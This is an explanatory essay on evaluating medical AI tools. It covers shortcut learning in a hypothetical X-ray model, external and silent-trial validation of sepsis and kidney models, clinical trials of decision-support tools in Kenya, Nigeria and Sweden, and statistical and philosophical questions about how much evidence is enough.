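Grote cites a study of models that appeared to diagnose COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Suppose the fictional X-ray tool relies on similar features, and its 1,000 test films came from two hospitals, only one of which puts its own marker on every film.

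| | Hospital with the marker | Hospital without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 39 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 85 of 160 | 10 of 790 |

The totals are still 45 of 50 and 95 of 950, so sensitivity and specificity remain 90%. The difference between the hospitals is suspicious, but patients at the first hospital may simply be sicker, with more obvious disease and more abnormalities that look like it.

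An autoencoder then finds a feature that responds to the marker. When researchers switch the feature off, the tool flags 28 patients at the first hospital instead of 124, including only 25 of the 40 who are ill. Covering the marker on the films gives nearly the same result. The tool was treating the marker as a sign of disease because ill patients were more common at the hospital that used the marker.

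A third hospital, which has no such marker, is considering using the tool to clear films that no human will read. The published sensitivity of 90% no longer supports that plan, because the tool found 31 of the 50 ill patients (62%) without help from the marker. The hospital should refuse to use the tool unsupervised unless a test on its own films gives a much better result, but it could still consider it as a second reader. The internal finding changed the decision because it pointed to the tool's dependence on the marker, which the published average had hidden. Covering the marker confirmed that dependence, so the hospital does not need to trust the autoencoder.

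In the other case, a hospital already uses the tool as a second reader on films from two brands of X-ray machine. An analyst finds a feature that distinguishes the brands and recommends withdrawing the tool. Switching the feature off changes almost none of the tool's flags, though the tool could still be using the brand through another route. But when the hospital tested the tool on its own films, the tool found 126 of 140 positive cases on one brand and 125 of 140 on the other, with similar false alarm rates.

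Whatever the feature does, the tool works about equally well on both machines, to within about seven percentage points. The analyst's finding gives the hospital no reason to withdraw it. If the hospital later buys a third brand of machine, the finding would be a good reason to test the tool on films from it first.

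## Evidence from clinical settings

The third hospital in the marker example could settle its doubts only by testing the tool on its own films. This is one of several kinds of study that test a product in conditions closer to real care. Each kind resolves an uncertainty that the others don't, and studies in which the tool's output affects care put patients at more risk.

| Study | What it settles | What it leaves open | What patients are exposed to |
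|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Whether performance holds for patients from other places or times | Whether it holds at a particular hospital | Use of their past records |
| Local validation | Whether it holds for that hospital's own past patients | Whether the live system gets the same data | Use of their past records |
| Silent trial | Whether the model works on live cases | What staff would do with the output | Very little, as care doesn't change |
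| Simulated use | How people respond to right and wrong outputs | Whether they respond that way on a busy day | Nothing, as the cases are old or acted |
| Prospective study in care | How staff and product work together | Whether the product caused any change in results | Any mistakes the product leads to |
| Randomised trial | Whether the product changes the outcome measured | Other hospitals, later versions and rare harms | The same mistakes, usually with closer monitoring |

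The order of testing can vary. A developer may run simulations before a silent trial, and a hospital buying a product that did well in a randomised trial elsewhere still has reason to test it locally.

### External validation of the Epic Sepsis Model

Many models lack even the evidence described in the first row of the table. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, reviewed research on AI for joint replacement and found that only 27 of 150 publications had tested a finished, unaltered model on outside patients. Twelve of those 27 were about a single commercial planning program.

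The best-known external validation in medical AI is of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the score when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

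Epic's sepsis score had an AUC of 0.63 in the study, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the study's alert threshold, it flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given many of these sepsis patients antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

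Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Epic had not miscalculated, but its figures described how well the score predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised.

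*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in external validations of this first version of the sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so a result from one hospital isn't conclusive either.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In the largest test so far, Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version did better than the old one at all four.

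| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The alert burden remained high, as staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have flagged about 42% of all cases there in advance. This lower figure is less serious than it seems, because an alert could hardly have come much earlier for those patients. The study did not measure whether either version saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

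### Local validation

The same study gives a good reason for local validation. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases, even though both used version 2 and had adjusted it to their own patients.

Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, compare local validation to the acceptance tests that hospitals run on new scanners. Staff first run the AI tool on the maker's reference cases to check that the installation works. They then test it on local cases, with enough from each subgroup. Finally, they try it on current patients before its output can affect any decision.

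### How a silent trial works

The last step is a silent trial, in which the hospital connects the model to its live data and runs it whenever staff would use its output. A separate team stores the outputs where clinicians can't see them, waits for the patients' outcomes and compares them with the outputs.

Live data often differ unexpectedly from past records. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower in the trial than on past records. One likely reason was that some entries in those records weren't available to the models at the time of prediction.

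*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at a children's hospital in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't.

The researchers first suspected that the model did worse because the new patients were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92. The first trial had led the team to repair the model rather than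 test it in care, and no child had an unnecessary invasive test because of the fault.

Nobody acts on the model's output during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether doctors would believe a warning, whether they would have time to respond or whether the response would help. It can show how many false alarms staff would have received, but not how soon they would start to ignore them.

A model's measured accuracy may depend on clinicians' judgement. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated, so a model that was right to disagree with the surgeons would have been marked wrong. But the model could not influence the surgeons' decisions. In the study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff could see the alerts. An alert might have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so the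 alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

A recent review of silent trials found large differences in how researchers run them. According to Adelaide University's summary, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials reported measures with little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist yet. A hospital that hears a product has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured.

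### Simulated use

Simulations can show how people respond to a model's mistakes without putting patients at risk. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. Wrong advice from an AI tool overturned an initially correct estimate in about 7% of consultations. Neither the tool's accuracy nor the experts' accuracy, measured separately, would have predicted that figure.

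Simulations, including the one by Bean and colleagues, are limited because participants know nobody will be hurt. A pathologist with forty real samples to report in a morning may check the tool's output less carefully than she did in the experiment, or ignore it.

### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is probably the most thoroughly studied language-model product in live care. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training rather than a medical degree. GPT-4o checks a patient's record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician with a warning they have to acknowledge.

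*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Several researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so relying on an automated grader would have made the tool look considerably better.

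The difference in patients' own reports was smaller. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because clinicians could apply what they had learned from the tool to patients they saw without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

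Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another supplied 90 and 585. In absolute terms, the confidence interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

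Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits did find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool. One explanation is that care really improved but the trial didn't detect it, because most primary care patients recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A child with an undetected defect might well seem no worse 14 days later, so the trial could have missed the benefit of catching it.

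Another explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. It comments on clinicians' notes, and the experts in both studies judged those notes. The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure, which is consistent with this explanation, although some of these groups were small. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

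### Better plans on paper in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model, so each patient had an unassisted and an assisted plan. Academic physicians compared the plans on paper. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, also assessed the plans. Neither group knew which plans were assisted.

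The academic physicians, who read about the patients, preferred the plans made with the model's help, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Health workers using the model ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of these conditions. Raman and colleagues attribute the favourable opinions to the health workers themselves, but the disagreement between the two groups of physicians is the most important finding.

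This is fairly strong evidence that reviews of written plans can overstate a tool's benefit. It doesn't prove that the reviews in Kenya did so, because the product, staff and clinics there were different.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a narrow tool on a much larger scale. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44% fewer readings.

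Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The investigators therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. If the extra cancers found at screening would have caused harm, fewer should turn up later. The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did, but it did not establish that the rate was lower. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

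Interval cancers are closer to what patients care about than an AUC is, but counting them is still a substitute for counting deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

### Why a more accurate model may not improve decisions

Clinicians often don't fully follow good advice from an AI. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. They may have been a little harsh, since a clinician in the room can know things that aren't in the record.

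A better model would have done little about this. If the other 82 alerts had also been appropriate and clinicians had followed them at the same rate, they would have fully followed only about 16 more good recommendations per 1,000 alerts. Persuading clinicians to follow the advice that was already good could have helped far more.

People can also trust a model too much, and they may do so more as it improves. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and doctors who know this check it carefully and catch six of the errors, so four reach patients. A better tool is wrong in only five of every 100 cases, but doctors have mostly stopped checking it and catch one in ten of its errors, so an average of 4.5 reach patients. These numbers are invented, but the pathology experiment suggests that the danger is real. Agweyu and colleagues add that long reliance on a tool could weaken clinicians'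 skills, which would make its errors harder to catch.

Good advice can also be badly timed. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first considered checking a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward. Penda moved the checks earlier and chose a fast model over slower ones that reason better about hard cases, because late advice changes few decisions. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another, so clinicians faced a series of pop-ups about notes they hadn't finished writing, a problem unrelated to the model's accuracy.

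Even a change in behaviour can be ambiguous. During the study, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that the tool helped clinicians improve their practice, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an interruption.

### Whether only trials with patient outcomes can suffice

These results support a demanding position, which can be set out as follows:

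1. A medical product is worth using only if patients do better with it, or do as well at lower cost.
2. Accuracy, expert ratings and even clinicians' decisions can all improve without patients doing better.
3. Without randomisation, it is hard to tell a product's effect from other differences between patients, clinicians and clinics.
4. Therefore, only randomised trials that measure patient outcomes are sufficient evidence for clinical use.

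Hardly any product meets this standard. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices found that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. Randomisation is not enough by itself either. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials and found that 81% had positive main results, but those results mostly concerned how well clinicians detected disease, not how patients fared.

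The Kenyan trial suggests that the usual objection to such trials, that they are slow and expensive, is only partly true. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks because the tool was already part of the clinics' record system, although the results took almost another year to appear. Rare outcomes are a more serious obstacle. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest effect on events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the same pace in the same clinics would take well over two years. *AI as an intervention* (2025) accepts patient outcomes as the goal but recommends silent trials first, so that developers pay for randomised trials only of models with a good chance of helping.

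A second objection is that model versions change before trial results come out. GPT-4o was well behind the best models by the time the Kenyan results were published, and Agweyu and colleagues call the results a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate. But much of what the trial revealed was about people, and clinicians' reluctance to act on red alerts might well persist with a newer model. A hospital could treat the old trial as evidence about how its staff use such a tool, and run a silent trial to check the new version's accuracy. This works only if staff treat the new version much as they treated the old one, and they may not, as the example of doctors who stop checking shows.

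The third reply is that low-risk tools don't warrant such trials, and premise 2 is weakest against this reply. Yapıcı finds the strongest near-term evidence for narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as identifying a joint implant on an X-ray. If a surgeon needs to know which implant a patient has, and a test shows that the tool names it correctly, a trial that counts surgical complications would add little, because the benefit of a correct answer is already clear. The benefit of a sepsis alert is not already clear, because it depends on whether someone responds and whether the response helps. Calling a tool low-risk because a human is supposed to check its results also assumes that the human will do so.

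The conclusion is too strong as a rule for every product, but the replies don't show that products that work by changing clinicians' decisions can do without trials. A health system that regularly updates such a tool could give each major version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first. It could then pool patients' outcomes across several versions into a larger trial, assuming the versions have similar effects.

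## How much evidence is enough

A study can show that a product makes serious mistakes less often than some stated rate, but not that it never makes them. Once someone has chosen that rate, statisticians can work out how many cases the study needs. Choosing the rate is harder, because it means deciding how much risk of harm the product's benefits justify.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers give the autonomous prescriber n independent cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

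(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If one error turns up, it takes about 4,700 cases.

People who monitor drug safety use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within subgroups. If only 120 of the 3,000 cases come from one group, the bound for that group is 2.5%. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 clean cases.

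Finding no errors is weak evidence of safety unless the search was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the people checking the prescriber's orders notice only half of its serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate doubles to 6/n, and 3,000 cases with no serious errors found rule out only rates above 1 in 500.

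### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

A maker could reach 3,000 test runs with much less work by writing 30 scenarios and running each one 100 times. But if the AI prescriber has handled a scenario correctly 99 times, a hundredth success adds little information, and none of the 100 runs shows what it would do with a patient unlike the 30 in the test.

Statisticians measure this overlap by the within-scenario correlation. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs of each scenario and a correlation of ρ, the usual approximation for the number of independent cases is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, that is

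3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 50.5 ≈ 59.

The bound is then 3/59, so the maker has ruled out only error rates above about 5%. With 3,000 separate cases, the bound would have been 0.1%.

Running each scenario 1,000 times only raises the effective number from 59 to just under 60, and more runs can never raise it above 60. The maker needs more scenarios, drawn from the kinds of patient the product will be used for. The maker can still use repeated runs to check whether the prescriber gives the same patient the same answer each time.

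The correlation is also hard to know, because testers who find no serious errors cannot tell whether such errors cluster within scenarios. They can estimate the clustering of minor errors and assume that serious ones behave similarly, or they can assume the worst case, in which the 30 scenarios count as only 30 cases and the bound is about 10%.

### Non-inferiority margins

For many products, it is unrealistic to expect a study to find no harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If no patient had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to develop them, so they added a comparison group.

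When some harm will happen with either method, researchers often test whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than an amount chosen before the study, called the non-inferiority margin. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin. The Swedish breast screening trial set a margin of 20% more interval cancers with AI. The upper end of its confidence interval was 18% more, so AI passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

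In that trial, a 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. Statistical analysis cannot determine whether 44% fewer readings would justify that risk. A stricter margin also requires a larger trial, since halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

A method that fails such a test may still be as good as the old one. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that the one large trial of an AI tool for ranking embryos did not demonstrate non-inferiority. This means the trial could not rule out a loss larger than the margin, which is a weaker finding than showing that the tool did worse.

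### Who fixes the tolerable rate

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which sets out a framework for funding AI projects, takes its formulas for error bounds from statistics but is unusually open that its cut-offs for error rates and its tolerance for risk are policy assumptions. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, conclude that the best level of performance varies with the model, the setting and the outcome, and want developers to agree that level with clinical users beforehand. Clinicians know a great deal about the consequences of errors, but that doesn't obviously entitle them to decide how many errors patients should bear.

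Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such decisions. The risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. The best-known version of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Evidence never completely proves a claim such as "this tool is safe enough to use", so anyone who accepts or rejects it may be wrong.
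2. How much evidence they should demand depends on how serious each mistake would be.
3. Deciding how serious a mistake would be is a value judgement.
4. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject claims.
5. Therefore, scientists have to make value judgements as part of doing science.

Rudner supports the second premise by comparing two factory tests. People should be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison before they accept that it doesn't, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He adds that the usual significance levels are justified only by habit, so a scientist who adopts the 5% level has taken a view on acceptable risk even if she hasn't thought about it.

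Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists read the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts using new criteria still disagreed and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Calling doubtful slides cancerous would tend to make regulation stricter than necessary, which would cost industry money, while calling them healthy would tend to make it too lax, which would harm public health. A larger study would reduce both risks, but one with just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

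The same thing can happen to the fictional X-ray tool. Suppose that ten of its 50 positive test films were doubtful, and that the tool flagged six of those and 39 of the other 40. Its measured sensitivity is 90%. If a different panel had called all ten doubtful films negative, sensitivity would have been 97.5%, and specificity only half a percentage point lower. This could happen without either panel making a mistake or meaning to favour anyone.

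### Whether experts can just report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's fourth premise. He thinks scientists should state how probable a claim is and leave others to decide how to act on it. If tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, that may be enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the claim will give one of them the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't help, because it is too strict for the less risky ones.

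Jeffrey is surely right about uses, but his objection does not refute the first three premises. When a hospital starts using a tool, someone has accepted that it is good enough, so Jeffrey has only moved the value judgement from the scientist to that person.

It is doubtful that Jeffrey has moved all of it. Rudner anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept such claims either, though he counts the problem among the most serious for his view. Douglas's examples are harder for him to answer. A hospital told that sensitivity is 97.5% can apply its own values to that figure, but it can't undo the panel's decision about doubtful films unless someone reports it. Experts can reduce the problem by giving results under both readings, but they can't do this for every choice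 they made. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion, on the practical ground that advisers have to put their results into a form policymakers can use.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that building a disease classifier already involves value judgements. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total weighted error, so developers have to decide how bad each type of error is. A model trained to treat one missed cancer as being as bad as 50 false alarms will flag more patients than one trained to treat it as being as bad as five. One could reply that developers should train the model to give calibrated probabilities and let users set the threshold. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, similarly thinks that some arguments that learning algorithms are value-laden are too quick,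 although he agrees that people make value judgements when they put the algorithms into practice.

Many products come with a threshold already set. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, consider this ethically problematic in diagnosis, because patients differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed disease. Some would rather have an unnecessary biopsy than live with doubt. Clinicians can ask about this when they discuss a suspicious scan with a patient, but when a tool clears hundreds of films that no human reads, someone has to choose one threshold for everybody.

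Even where a patient or family can decide, giving them a number may not be enough. *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (Birch, 2023) discusses models used to detect signs of awareness in the brain activity of patients who cannot respond outwardly. A high proportion of these models' positive results are wrong. Birch argues that giving a family this raw proportion may confuse, alarm and mislead them, and proposes a procedure for working out a probability for the particular patient. This keeps Jeffrey's division of labour but requires the expert to do much more than report a statistic.

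### The value of more information

If people have to weigh harms anyway, they can do it explicitly with value-of-information analysis. This compares the result a decision-maker can expect from acting on present evidence with the result they could expect from acting after learning more. The difference is the most that further evidence could be worth.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, apply the method to models that decide who gets a treatment. They measure a model's usefulness by its net benefit,

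NB = P(true positive) − P(false positive) × z / (1 − z),

where z is the predicted risk above which doctors treat. The fraction z / (1 − z) is a value judgement in numerical form. Treating everyone above a 10% risk, for example, implies that helping one patient who needs treatment is worth treating nine who don't.

One example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, with more aggressive treatment for patients whose risk exceeds 2%. That threshold implies that the benefit of one true positive equals the harm of 49 false positives. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model gave a net benefit equivalent to two more true positives per 1,000 decisions than treating everyone aggressively. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 fewer to 5.5 more, and the probability that the model was really better was 76%.

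A rule requiring statistical significance would reject this model. Doctors would then treat everyone, which has a lower expected benefit on the same evidence. Sadatsafavi and colleagues would use the model and separately ask whether more research is worthwhile. They calculate that removing all the uncertainty would gain an average of 0.5 true positives per 1,000 decisions. With 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that comes to 400 true positives a year, or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments. Validation studies often reuse existing data, so another one seems worth the money.

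No real study removes all the uncertainty. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows how to calculate the value of a study of a given size. The method simulates many possible results of the study, finds the best decision after each one and averages the benefits.

Both analyses cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample, not the possibility that the sample differs from the hospital's patients or that doctors ignore the model. The 2022 analysis also assumes a decision-maker who is neutral about risk and so treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a certain loss equal to its average.

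### The cost of delay

Time spent on research can cost patients something too. Suppose a tool would affect 10,000 patients a year. There is an 80% chance that it averts five bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, or 50 a year, and a 20% chance that it causes 50 a year. The expected result of using it now is

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 averted a year.

If the hospital knew for certain whether the tool helped, it would use it only if it did, and could expect to avert 0.8 × 50 = 40 bad outcomes a year. That is ten more than it could expect to avert without knowing.

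If the tool has a useful life of five years, using it from the start averts an expected 150 bad outcomes. Waiting T years for a conclusive study, with the tool unused meanwhile, averts an expected 40 × (5 − T). Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the study takes less than 1.25 years. A hospital that waited for a two-year study would avert an expected 120 bad outcomes, 30 fewer than one that used the tool from the start without further evidence.

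Instead of waiting, a hospital can usually use the tool for everyone, monitor the results and stop if they are bad. It then averts 30 a year until it knows the tool's effect and 40 a year afterwards. In that case, a study done before use is better only if learning during use would take more than four times as long. It might, because without a comparison group staff may not be able to tell the tool's effect from a change in the patients. Randomly giving the tool to half the patients averts only 15 a year during the trial, but may establish the tool's effect much sooner. This comparison holds only if the hospital would actually stop using a tool with bad results. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that evidence about AI in care has to keep evolving, because the performance of a model, such as one for sepsis, can drift.

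The calculation so far gives harms caused and harms averted the same weight. Many doctors would give harms caused more weight, because they feel more responsible for a patient their tool injured than for one whose disease they failed to stop. If each harm caused counts w times as much as each harm averted, using the tool now is worth 40 − 10w a year, and the longest study worth waiting for is 1.25w years.

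| Weight on harms caused | Value of using the tool now, per year | Longest study worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.25 years |
| 2 | 20 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 10 | 3.75 years |
| 4 | 0 | 5 years |

If the weight is above four, the hospital should not use the tool without more evidence. Two hospitals that agree on every fact could therefore reach opposite decisions by choosing different weights. The extra weight can be challenged, because a patient who dies for lack of a warning loses as much as one who dies because of a false reassurance. But the tool may harm different patients from those it helps, which averages hide.

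The 80% figure can also be disputed. A sceptic who put the chance of benefit at only 60% would, with equal weights, wait up to 3.3 years. The tool's maker is likely to be more optimistic, which is a reason not to rely on its estimate alone.

### Two hard cases for a universal threshold

A single threshold for every hospital and use could avoid these disputes. A regulator might require, for example, any tool that reads X-rays to detect at least 85% of serious findings, with the whole confidence interval above that figure. Such a rule would be easy to understand and hard for makers to bargain down, and it would give patients in poor areas the same protection as everyone else.

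In a hypothetical rural clinic with no radiologist, nurses reading the films notice 40% of serious findings, while an AI tool finds 70%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, the nurses would find 20 of the ill patients and the tool 35. The universal rule would be wrong for this clinic, because barring the tool would leave 15 more patients undiagnosed. The rule would be right for a city hospital where radiologists find 45 of the 50, because replacing them with the tool would leave ten more undiagnosed.

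The clinic also needs less evidence because the tool is much better than the alternative there. If it finds 21 of 30 positive films from the clinic, the confidence interval is wide, from 51% to 85%, but all of it lies above 40%. At a prevalence of 5%, a test on about 600 films would be enough. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) supports this reasoning in general terms. It says assessors should justify the evidence they require by how severe the errors are, how they are distributed, whether they can be reversed, and what alternatives are feasible.

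Accepting a weaker tool because a clinic has no radiologist carries risks. Each false alarm might send a healthy patient on a day's journey to the city. A tool that finds 70% of cases could also become an excuse for never hiring a radiologist, leaving the clinic's patients with a standard no one would accept in the city. An approval that expires after a few years would partly address that concern. The clinic should still test the tool on its own films, even if the alternative is poor.

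The second case is a disease that 40 people a year develop in one country. Collecting 3,000 of them for a test would take 75 years. Even if ten similar countries pooled their patients, it would take seven and a half years, and the tool would be obsolete by then. Requiring every test to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would effectively ban tools for rare diseases, whose patients often have few other options.

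Suppose a tool for this disease has made no serious errors in 60 cases. Its error rate could still be as high as 5%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility. If the tool only prompts doctors to order a blood test that confirms or excludes the disease, and they still investigate patients it doesn't flag, the answer is probably yes, because a 5% error rate would mean some wasted blood tests.

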